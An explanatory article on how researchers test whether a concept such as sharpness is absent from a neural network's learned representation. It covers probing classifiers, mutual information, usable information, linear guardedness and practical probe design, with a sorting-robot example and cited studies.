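# Testing whether a needed concept is absent from a learned representation

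## Why test whether a concept is missing?

Researchers test for a missing concept by checking whether the numbers that a trained neural network computes from an input encode some property of that input, such as whether a photographed object is sharp. These tests are especially important when people use the same numbers to work out what an ambiguous training signal was supposed to teach. If the numbers do not encode the intended property, it cannot be among the possible answers, however carefully people choose between them.

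The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into numbers. Its output for one input at one layer (one stage of the computation) is the representation, which is a vector, or ordered list, of numbers called activations. For example, an image of red-handled scissors might produce (0.9, 0.4, −0.2), though real representations usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers keep the encoder frozen during the tests, meaning that they do not train it any further, because further training could teach it the concept they are testing for.

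Testing for a concept requires labelled examples, so a concept here means a property of inputs that people can label, such as "red", "sharp" or "contains a negation". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses the word more broadly for any distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description.

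Barez and colleagues explain that a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so one activation may not be enough to identify a concept such as "red". People therefore read concepts with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept label from the frozen representation. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For example, a probe for "red" might multiply the three numbers above by 1, 0.5 and −1, add the results, and predict "red" whenever the total exceeds 0.5. The scissors score 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the probe predicts "red".

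Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, ran this procedure on small image classifiers. They froze each network up to a chosen layer, fitted a linear probe to images with and without snakes, and repeated this at other layers. They did the same for a more abstract concept, an abrupt change from fine detail to a smooth surface. The snake probe became more accurate with depth, and at the earliest layer the concept did not appear to be present. Probes for the change in detail did best at intermediate layers and worse again near the end. Someone who probed only the earliest layer could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the network had no concept of a snake, so a claim of absence applies only to the layer tested.

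In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular network architectures could and could not represent. Researchers who later used probing mostly looked for properties that were present. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Other groups soon extended the approach to sentence vectors and recurrent networks. By 2019 researchers had used probes to recover many properties, but they had much less experience showing that a property was missing.

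### The sorting robot

Suppose engineers train a robot to pick dangerous items out of mixed household waste. In the training set, every dangerous item is both red and sharp (red-handled scissors, a red box cutter), and no harmless item is red or sharp. The engineers intend the labels to mark sharp items, but "red" fits the labels just as well.

To find out what the labels were meant to teach, the engineers use a system that lists concepts that can be read from the encoder's representation and fit the labels at least roughly. Each entry is a candidate hypothesis, a concept or a rule built from concepts that the engineers might have intended. The list is red, metal and large. Metal and large are included because most of the dangerous items happened to be metal and fairly big. The system then prompts a person to choose.

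Suppose the encoder does not represent sharpness, the concept that the intended goal depends on. Then none of the three choices on the list is right, and the person picks "red", which fits best. Some weeks later, a small shard of clear glass comes down the belt. "Red" lets it through, as "metal" or "large" would have. If the encoder gives both the shard and a smooth glass pebble the vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), then no rule computed from those three numbers, including rules nobody has thought of yet, can set aside the shard and leave the pebble.

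*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) contains a small example of how an encoder can come to lack an obvious concept. Inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. Nothing in the training objective favours keeping x₂, so the network can discard it. In the robot's training set, redness already predicts every label, which makes sharpness redundant in much the same way. However, an encoder first trained on a broad collection of images may well represent sharpness anyway, and the only way to know is to test.

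### Why a list of candidates assumes coverage

Choosing the best candidate from a list does not show whether any candidate is good, and the usual calculation can hide this problem. Suppose the three candidates start out equally plausible, and the observed labels have probability 0.02 if the engineers meant "red" and 0.001 under each of the other two. Bayes' rule divides each of these probabilities by their sum, 0.022, so "red" ends up at about 91%. If all three probabilities were a hundred times smaller, "red" would still end up at about 91%, because the common factor cancels. The calculation divides all the probability among the listed candidates, so it assigns none to a concept that is not on the list.

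The easy case is when an alert person objects that none of the three is right and suggests "sharp", which gives us a named concept to test for. But one entry on the list fits every training label, so the person has little reason to look for another. Methods such as *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which generate several readings of the labels and then use a few extra labels to choose among them, can't choose a reading they didn't generate. A list that was complete at first can also become incomplete later, when the world changes and a model's concepts no longer fit it (a problem known as model splintering).

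Research on robot learning offers a close real parallel to red and sharp. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, noted that methods for learning a goal from human input use that input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is. To address this, they added a second estimate, called situational confidence, of how well the robot's hypotheses explain what the person does. When every hypothesis explains it badly, confidence should be low for all of them.

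They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot's features included distance to a laptop on the table but not distance to a person. In one arrangement, the remedy worked and confidence stayed low for every hypothesis. When the person started in a different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. The algorithm inferred from a single such path, with high confidence, that the aim was to stay away from the laptop.

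Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence, because other participants had chosen their paths without regard to the laptop. The sorting robot's training set has no examples that would lower confidence in this way. Its items are red exactly when they are sharp, so "red" fits the labels perfectly and checking the fit would not reveal a problem.

### A missing concept is not an unfamiliar input

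Out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, may miss the glass shard. Many of them measure how far an input's representation lies from the representations of the training data. In the invented example, the shard has the same representation as an ordinary pebble, because it is unusual only in its sharpness, which the encoder does not represent. A detector can also flag an input when the needed concept is present. If the encoder did represent sharpness and a two-metre saw came down the belt, the saw's representation would still lie far from those of the training data.

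*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) uses the term "feature collapse" to mean that a model gives a novel input the same representation as a known one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced something close to this by training a network only on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, and its representations of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector had an AUC of only 0.537. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random dog image as more foreign than a random familiar image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

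A poor detector could be to blame, so Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to a probe. They used larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and fitted a linear classifier directly to representations of images labelled as familiar or foreign. On the harder image sets, even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that works from the representation. That claim is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports, because a linear classifier tests only what a weighted sum can recover.

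The loss can extend to differences that any person would see at a glance. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on a single kind of image. It proves that if such a network compresses its input as far as the labels permit, its representation keeps no information about which kind of image the input is, provided that this information is independent of what separates the classes. Real networks do not compress that far, so the paper also reports experiments. One experiment used the confidence of a network trained to classify images of colon tissue to detect handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and other outside images. With the true positive rate fixed at 95%, the false positive rate averaged 53.0%, and was 38.2% for handwritten digits, where a perfect detector would score zero. A detector using the representation of DINOv2, a network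 pretrained on a wide variety of images, averaged 0.0%.

The colon network still held a good deal of the information that distinguishes tissue from a digit, but the first detector, which relied on the confidence score, made poor use of it. In the same experiments, when Yang and colleagues replaced that score with a distance measured in the network's own representation, the average fell from 53.0% to 12.5%. They say that they did not measure the information to be zero.

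### The tests and the two ways they go wrong

Three kinds of test address the problem more directly than a novelty alarm. The first is a probe, a classifier trained to recover a named concept from the representation, using labels that played no part in training the encoder, and then tested on new examples. The second uses minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one concept and as little else as possible, such as a whole glass pebble and a broken one, to check whether the representation changes when the concept does. The third is a completeness score, which measures how much of a model's accuracy can be recovered from a list of concepts alone. A low score suggests that the list is missing something, even if nobody can yet name it.

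Completeness matters most for concept bottleneck models, which predict a fixed list of concepts and then predict the label from those predictions. Barez and colleagues note that these models have traditionally needed a complete list in advance, and that they lose accuracy when it omits relevant features.

Any of these tests can err in either direction. A false absence is a finding that a concept is missing when the representation carries it. Judging the colon network by its confidence score alone would have produced one. Barez and colleagues warn that low probe accuracy can mean either that the property is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and they list "not encoded" among the conclusions not to draw from low accuracy alone. ("Absent" needs its own definition, since a representation can carry a concept that a weighted sum cannot recover.) A false absence leads to wasted work.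 The engineers photograph several thousand blades, pay people to label them, and retrain the encoder to add a concept that the representation already carried.

A false presence is the opposite error, in which a test indicates that the concept is present but the representation carries only something correlated with it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on how common each word is. Konz and colleagues similarly worried that their own probes for the change from fine detail to smooth surface might have learned only to detect the edges of objects.

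If the sorting robot's engineers fit and score a sharpness probe on items like those in the training set, the probe can be right every time by detecting redness. "Sharp" then joins the list of candidates, the person correctly picks it, and the robot goes on sorting by colour under the new name. The engineers now trust the list more than they did before the test, even though the robot still lets the glass shard through.

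Which error is worse depends on what the machine is used for. If engineers wrongly conclude that the concept is absent, they can estimate the cost of the unnecessary data collection and retraining beforehand, and they may discover the mistake when retraining brings no improvement. Wrongly concluding that the concept is present does no harm until an item arrives that is sharp but not red. For a machine that keeps blades away from people's hands, the engineers should probably accept a fair amount of needless data collection to avoid this second error. If the robot were sorting toys by colour and shape, they might reasonably decide the other way.

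## What does it mean for a concept to be absent?

An encoder can lack a concept in several senses. The representation may carry no information about the concept, or it may carry information that a particular kind of probe cannot extract, or that no weighted sum of the activations reveals. Researchers also sometimes treat a concept as missing when the representation carries it but the network does not use it. Establishing one kind of absence does not necessarily establish another, and the right repair depends on which kind applies.

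### No information at all

The strongest claim is that the concept and the representation have zero mutual information. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about the concept:

I(C; R) = H(C) − H(C | R)

Here C is the concept label and R is the representation. H(C) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits before R is known, and H(C | R) is the average uncertainty once R is known. If half the items on the sorting robot's belt are sharp, H(C) is 1 bit. Suppose an encoder produces only two vectors, equally often, and 80% of the items with one vector are sharp, compared with 20% of the items with the other. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is about 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. It would be zero only if half the items with each vector were sharp.

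Few encoders are likely to meet this condition. The encoder gives the glass shard and the pebble the same vector, but it may still give knives and pebbles different vectors, in which case the mutual information is above zero. The mutual information also depends on the mix of inputs. On the robot's training set, a representation that carries redness carries the full bit of information about sharpness, because objects there are red exactly when they are sharp.

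The data-processing inequality limits what an encoder can do. For any function f applied to an input X,

I(C; f(X)) ≤ I(C; X)

so computation can lose information about a concept but never add any. If the robot's camera is too blurred to show whether an edge is sharp, no encoder can restore the difference. The engineers can check for this cheaply, by asking people to label sharpness from the same images that the encoder receives. The inequality also shows when nothing is lost. If an encoder gives every input its own vector, then one could in principle look up which input produced a vector, and the representation must hold everything about the concept that the input does.

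Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this reasoning to BERT, a language network that gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. They assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to words in two different sentences. BERT computes the vectors from the sentence, so by the inequality they hold no more information about grammar than the sentence does. Under the assumption, the vectors also identify the sentence, so the sentence holds no more than the vectors, and the two amounts are equal. If probing means measuring mutual information, we therefore know before probing BERT how much its vectors hold relative to the sentence, and a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

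Pimentel and colleagues supported their assumption only informally, arguing that two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a vector because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, gave a proof for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The proof doesn't cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only model. It shows that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, which means that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token.

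The proof has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU and tanh qualify.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

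The squared distance between the vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of points that has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which rules out zero everywhere, so randomly drawn weights have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. They then show that a gradient step cannot map a region that has volume onto a set that has none, so training does not create collisions either.

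They also searched directly for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two vectors that coincided in any model or layer they tested. In another experiment, they recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small. They did this by trying candidate tokens one at a time until the resulting vector matched.

In any model that meets the conditions, this rules out the strongest kind of absence for properties determined by the text alone, such as whether a prompt contains a negation. It does not help with the sorting robot, because Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem and note that non-smooth activation functions can produce collisions. Many image networks use one such function, ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. An image encoder may therefore give a shard and a pebble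 exactly the same vector.

The result is easy to overread, even for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. That is correct if "information" means mutual information, which counts any difference between two vectors, however small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of the two closest prompts in their sample were only 0.001 apart. A probe fitted to a few thousand labelled examples has to find a pattern that holds across many inputs, and it may well fail to find one in such small, irregular differences.

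Mutual information is also difficult to measure, and the difficulty makes absence much harder to show than presence. Pimentel and colleagues used the fact that a probe's cross-entropy (the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label) can never be lower than H(C | R). This gives

I(C; R) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy of the probe

A good probe therefore shows that information is present. A probe that does no better than guessing shows only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is always true. For this reason they recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex. Many researchers instead prefer simple probes because they worry that a complex one will learn the task for itself.

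Their own experiments show how much even a strong probe can underestimate the information in a representation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's vectors and once from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They assume that a BERT vector identifies the word, and therefore its fastText vector, so BERT should carry at least as much information. But in six of the languages, the estimate for BERT was lower. For Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech and the fastText probe left 0.23. They attribute the results that contradict their assumption to limited training data, although they had trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best.

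### Nothing that a given probe can use

Mutual information can include differences that nobody is able to use, so a more useful definition has to specify who is trying to use them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader without the key.

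Their replacement, V-information, measures what a chosen family of predictors V can get out of the representation. In the setting of a probe, V might be all linear probes, or all neural networks of a certain size. The definition has two parts:

H_V(C | R) = the lowest expected value of −log f[R](C) that any predictor f in V achieves

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C | ∅) − H_V(C | R)

∅ means that the predictor receives no input, so H_V(C | ∅) is the loss of the best constant guess. V-information is the amount by which using the input reduces that loss. Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals the variance of the label times R², the measure of fit in linear regression.

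A concept is absent in this second sense when I_V(R → C) is zero for a given predictor family V, so a claim of absence is incomplete without V. Suppose one family contains another and both can make any constant guess. They have the same baseline, and the larger family's best predictor is at least as good, so the larger family can use at least as much information. A concept can therefore be absent for linear probes and present for neural networks, but not the other way round. This ordering applies to the best predictor in each family; with limited data, a large network may do worse than a linear probe, much as the BERT probes did worse than the fastText ones.

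V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no mutual information but makes the message far more useful to an ordinary reader. A network's layers can do something similar to an image. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information the network will get about whether it shows a snake, but later layers can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. This would explain why the snake probe of Konz and colleagues improved with depth.

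No experiment can show that a concept is absent for every possible probe. Belrose and colleagues (2023) point out in *LEACE* that, in the worst case, a representation could encrypt a concept so that nobody could feasibly decode it. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such an encoding, but no finite set of failed probes can rule it out. Any practical finding of absence therefore applies only to some family V of probes.

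### Not linearly readable

Linear probes are the most common choice of V, and for them absence has an exact geometric meaning. Belrose and colleagues consider predictors that output a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and score them with any non-negative, convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two losses. They prove that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any such loss, if and only if every class has the same mean representation. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that inputs with the concept and inputs without it have the same mean representation. Belrose and colleagues call this condition linear guardedness. Equivalently, each activation has zero covariance with the label.

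If the class means are equal, no linear predictor does better than a constant. Replacing every input's representation with the mean of its class cannot raise the average loss, because the predictor is linear and the loss is convex. Every input then has the same vector and receives the same prediction, so the original predictor was no better than a constant. Conversely, if a constant is already optimal for cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression uses, then no small change in the weights can reduce the loss. The effect of such a change is proportional to the difference between the class means, so that difference must be zero.

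A representation can meet this condition and still determine the concept exactly. Suppose the robot's encoder produces two activations, a and b, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. An item is sharp exactly when the product a × b is +1. The sharp items are at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which average to (0, 0), and the others are at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which also average to (0, 0). By the theorem, the best logistic regression gives both activations zero weight and predicts a probability of one half for every item. Yet the product identifies every sharp item. The mutual information between the activations and sharpness is therefore one bit, while the V-information for linear probes is zero.

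Someone who picks a threshold by hand can still do better than chance. The rule "sharp if a + b − 1 is above zero" uses only a weighted sum and a constant, and it is right three times out of four:

| a | b | Sharp? | a + b − 1 | Rule's guess | Cross-entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | sharp | 0.45 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | not sharp | 0.45 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | not sharp | 0.45 |
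| −1 | −1 | yes | −3 | not sharp | 4.40 |

The rule's 75% accuracy does not contradict the theorem, which covers cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines, but not accuracy. Accuracy counts every error equally, however far the score is from the threshold, and this kind of loss is not convex. Logistic regression penalises confident errors heavily. If the score goes into a logistic model, the one mistake has a loss of 4.40 bits and the average over the four cases is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for always predicting one half. Logistic regression therefore does not select the rule.

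It does not cover AUC either, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, because AUC depends on how a score ranks pairs of examples. In the case above, every linear score has an AUC of 0.5 because the scores of each class are spread symmetrically around the same point, but less symmetrical cases can have a different AUC. Suppose a single activation is 0 for every blunt item, +1 for three quarters of the sharp items and −3 for the rest. Both classes have a mean of 0, so logistic regression again learns nothing. Ranking items by the raw activation still places a sharp item above a blunt one three times out of four, which gives an AUC of 0.75. A report that a concept is "not linearly readable" should therefore name both the loss used to fit the probe and the measure used to score it.

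Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to build a method, also called LEACE, that removes a concept from a representation by making the class means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. They applied it to BERT's representations of short biographies labelled by gender. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. So an encoder can lack a concept in the linear sense and remain almost as useful for a related task.

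Some gender information may remain, since equal means do not make a representation independent of the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests its own erased representations with nonlinear probes for this reason. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) warn in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that information about the erased concept may still leak through a log-linear classifier (the kind that logistic regression fits) that works from erased representations. Belrose and colleagues explain that the output probabilities of a classifier with several classes can reveal the concept to a second classifier that takes them as input. Although each step looks linear, the combination is not, so the theorem does not cover it.

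### Carried but not used

A concept can be perfectly readable and still have no effect on what a network does. The robot's encoder might carry sharpness while the classifier on top of it decides by redness alone. Whether that counts as representing sharpness depends on what "represent" means. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word more strictly than most machine-learning researchers do. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

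- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property. The test is whether a probe for it succeeds.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task. The test is to reduce the information in the activations, leave everything else about them unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property for a particular input. The test is to correct them towards the true label and see whether the output improves.

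Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Misrepresentation is easy to confuse with absence. If the encoder distinguishes most sharp objects from blunt ones but places the glass shard among the blunt ones, it has misrepresented the shard. The representation still contains information about sharpness, and a probe would find it on other items.

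A model can depend on a concept most at a different layer from the one where probes read it best. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. Performance dropped most at layer 11, whereas linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers.

In larger language models, the researchers erased information about parts of speech at every layer. This raised LLaMA 7B's loss at predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random part of the representation of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses the information, but the size of the effect depends on the erasure method. An older method raised the loss to 3.24, which the researchers attribute to damage to other useful features. Harding's requirement that everything else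 remain unchanged is hard to meet in practice.

Whether the current classifier uses a concept is largely irrelevant to listing candidate hypotheses, because the list concerns what the engineers meant. If the classifier ignores sharpness but the listing system can read it from the encoder, "sharp" can appear on the list, a person can choose it, and the engineers can then train a new classifier that uses it. A test of use would show that sharpness plays no part in the robot's decisions, which is the problem the list is meant to fix.

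### What the listing method can read

For a candidate list, a concept counts as absent when the method that builds the list cannot recover it from the representation. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, V should be the family of predictors that the listing method uses. If the robot's system proposes only concepts that a weighted sum can recover, sharpness in the form of a × b will never appear on the list for a person to choose, even though the encoder carries a full bit about it.

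Harding similarly argues that researchers who want to find out what a network uses should choose probes that are plausible stand-ins for the later part of the network. If that part is linear, the probes should be too. When the purpose is to check a candidate list, the probe should stand in for the listing method instead. A probe more powerful than the listing method could find a × b and lead the engineers to trust a list that cannot include it. If the probe is weaker, it could miss a concept that the method would have found, and the engineers could retrain the encoder unnecessarily.

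The probe has to match the system's whole procedure. A system that reads two concepts linearly can still combine them into a rule that isn't a weighted sum. In the invented case, a system that reads a and b separately and then considers rules such as "a and b agree" would find sharpness, so a single linear probe would underestimate what the system can find. A system may also be able to read a concept but leave it off the list, perhaps because it examines only a fixed set of directions in the representation. In that case, a successful probe shows that the fault is in the search, not in the encoder.

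Powerful probes still help engineers decide what to repair after a matched probe has failed. If a small neural network detects sharpness where the linear probe could not, the engineers can keep the encoder and extend the listing method. If the neural network also fails, they have some reason to suspect the encoder, but they should first check that people can tell sharp items from blunt ones in the camera's images. If people cannot, the engineers may need to improve the camera first.

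## How is a probe run on held-out concept labels?

To test whether the robot's encoder represents sharpness, the engineers fit a probe to the encoder's outputs for images of sharp and blunt items, then score it on images they held out. Fitting the probe is usually quick, and most of the effort goes into choosing examples that make the score meaningful.

The labels must be new to the encoder as well as to the probe. If the engineers had trained the encoder on the same sharpness labels, it might separate those images but still mix up new sharp and blunt items, which would make the probe's score too high.

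### Choosing the examples

The engineers first need a labeling rule that different people would apply the same way, such as "an item is sharp if an exposed edge or point could cut skin". They also have to choose negatives, the examples without the concept. If the blunt items are all socks and cardboard, a probe can score well by detecting glass and metal. Spoons, marbles and unbroken bottles are better negatives because they resemble sharp items in other respects.

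Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tightly controlled the negatives by generating images in a driving simulator. They studied six vision-language models small enough to be candidates for the computers used in vehicles. Each model takes an image and a written question. A vision encoder processes the image, a projector converts the result into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

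The researchers used a simulator to render traffic scenes that were identical except for one property. They varied whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel was present, how many there were, which of a truck's blinkers was lit, which side of the road a pedestrian was on, and which way a pedestrian or bicycle was heading. For each version they made 500 images at each of several distances, mostly from 5 to 50 metres. The simulator also supplied the labels, so nobody had to judge the images by eye.

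Some concepts have more than two values. *FactoryBench* (2026), a set of test questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, includes a probe for the type of fault in a recording. The researchers kept the six most frequent types and left out the rest. Grouping the rare faults as "other" would have created a class whose members had little in common, making the accuracy hard to interpret.

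### Splitting by context

A random split can make a probe look much better than it is. Suppose the engineers photograph 200 items ten times each and choose 80% of the photographs at random for fitting. The chance that a test photograph shows an item with no photographs in the fitting set is about 0.2⁹, or less than one in a million. The probe can therefore score well by recognising individual items. To prevent this, the engineers should keep all the photographs of an item on the same side of the split, and preferably hold out a whole kind of item or a whole sorting site.

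For most of their concepts, Theodoridis and colleagues fitted the probes on eight simulated towns, tuned them on a ninth and tested them on a tenth. They also tested the pedestrian probes on 168 real photographs. The probes correctly identified whether a pedestrian was present in 82% to 98% of the photographs, depending on the model, which is good evidence that they had not simply learned the simulator's graphics.

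A split by combination holds out particular pairings of concepts. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used one in an early attempt to define "the network has this concept" in a testable way. They drew on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts and wrote a series of pass-or-fail checks modelled on programmers' unit tests. One operation, "has concept", returned true if a linear probe could detect the concept in the encoder's output.

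The images showed simple shapes in 18 classes, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge. In the harder setting, all the examples of a concept came from a single class, so every "horizontal" image might also contain smooth-edged ovals. The probes scored above 99% on new images from the classes used for fitting. On unseen classes, such as horizontal rectangles, accuracy fell to around 75%, still well above guessing. The probes scored higher when they were fitted on 15 classes and tested on the other three.

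A random split would have tested only familiar combinations and given the 99% figure. For the sorting robot, the relevant combination is "sharp and transparent", so the engineers could fit the probe without any broken glass and then test it on broken glass. A low score would show that the pattern the probe found in knives and tins does not carry over to broken glass, though the encoder could still represent sharpness.

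### Choosing a layer and pooling the vectors

Many encoders produce several vectors for each input. At every layer, a vision transformer computes a vector for each patch of the image, and a language model computes one for each token. A probe needs a single vector of fixed length, so researchers usually pool these vectors, most simply by averaging them.

Averaging patch vectors can remove the concept before the probe is run. For example, an image of a truck might have two patches, one for each blinker, where a lit blinker produces the vector (1, 0) and an unlit one produces (0, 1). If only one blinker is lit, the average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever side it is on, so no probe can recover the side from the average. Concatenating the left and right vectors instead gives (1, 0, 0, 1) when the left blinker is lit and (0, 1, 1, 0) when the right one is, which a linear probe can easily separate.

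Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar result in real models. When they probed averaged vectors from the vision encoders, accuracy at identifying which blinker was lit was close to chance. They then averaged the left and right halves of the image separately and joined the results. At 5 metres, accuracy rose above 90% in one model and above 85% in another. They therefore take a failure on averaged vectors to show only that the individual patches do not linearly encode the concept, because the arrangement of the patches may still reveal it.

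The pooling, like the probe, should match the system that builds the candidate list. If that system uses averaged vectors and averaging removes sharpness, the engineers can fix the problem by changing the pooling, without replacing the encoder.

The prompt can also affect the probe's result. In the language-model part of the driving models, accuracy on the blinkers at short distances rose from roughly 55% to 95% within one or two middle layers. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the language model uses the question to infer the answer from spatial detail the vision encoder preserved. A prompt about sharpness might similarly make sharpness readable when the robot's usual prompt would not. The probe should therefore use the same prompt as the listing system.

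If the engineers can choose the layer, they should choose it without looking at the test scores, because picking the highest-scoring layer favours layers that happened to do well on those test examples. *FactoryBench* probed all 37 sets of vectors in Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from its input embeddings to its last layer. It selected a layer by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the probe on part of the training data and scoring it on the rest.

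### Fitting and scoring

Activations can differ greatly in scale, so researchers often standardise them first by subtracting each activation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes fitting easier and does not change whether a linear probe can separate the classes. The mean, the standard deviation and anything else calculated from the data before fitting must come from the training examples alone. In *FactoryBench*, the researchers also compressed the activations to 256 dimensions, and they recalculated that compression within each round of cross-validation.

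The engineers should then fit a linear probe and a stronger one, such as a neural network with one hidden layer, and tune both on validation examples. Theodoridis and colleagues used only linear probes, but they tried several learning rates for each and repeated the whole process ten times. The ten scores usually differed little. Because each test set had only 50 images per class, they also calculated the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for every score, which was on average about eight percentage points below the observed accuracy. The main patterns still held at these lower values, but small differences between layers or models probably mean little.

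### Floors and ceilings

An accuracy of 78% could be excellent or worthless. It is worthless if 78% of the test items are blunt, because a probe that always predicts "blunt" would do just as well. To interpret the number, the engineers need a floor, which is the score of a method that does not use the concept in the representation, and a ceiling, which is roughly the best score that the images and labels allow. They can then calculate

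rescaled score = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose 60% of the test items are blunt, the probe scores 78%, and the best attainable score is 90%. The rescaled score is (0.78 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.6, so the probe's score is 60% of the way from the majority-guess score to the best attainable score.

Theodoridis and colleagues use a simpler version in which the floor is random guessing, the ceiling is 1, and any negative score becomes zero. This lets them compare concepts with different numbers of classes. An accuracy of 60% becomes a score of 0.5 with five possible counts but only 0.2 with two possible directions.

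The choice of floor can reverse the conclusion. *FactoryBench* reports that a linear probe of Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.83 at detecting whether a recording contained a fault. The researchers compared this with several baselines that could serve as the floor. One was the same probe fitted to shuffled labels, which shows how far a probe can get by memorising its training examples. Others were a probe of an untrained encoder with the same architecture, and a baseline with no network that used only simple statistics of each sensor channel, such as its mean and maximum. The rescaled scores below use a ceiling of 1.

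| Floor | Accuracy of the floor | Rescaled score of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled labels | about 0.49 | about 0.67 |
| Majority guess ("no fault") | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Statistics of the sensor readings | 0.83 | 0 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.84 | −0.06 |

Comparing the probe with the first three floors suggests that the representation carries the concept. Comparing it with the last two suggests that training added nothing to the concept, because even random weights preserve enough of the sensor readings for a linear probe to find the fault. Both conclusions are correct. Researchers who want to know what the model learned should compare it with the untrained encoder. If engineers want to know whether "faulty" could appear on a candidate list, the relevant floor is the majority guess, because a concept can be listed whether or not training put it in the representation.

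The distinction matters more for fault type, where the probe scored 0.49, compared with 0.52 for the untrained encoder and about 0.17 for guessing among six types. The researchers call this a "representational gap", meaning that the trained model shows no learned representation of fault type. That description is reasonable, but they also say the result does not mean the information is absent. By the definition used here, fault type is linearly readable, though not very accurately.

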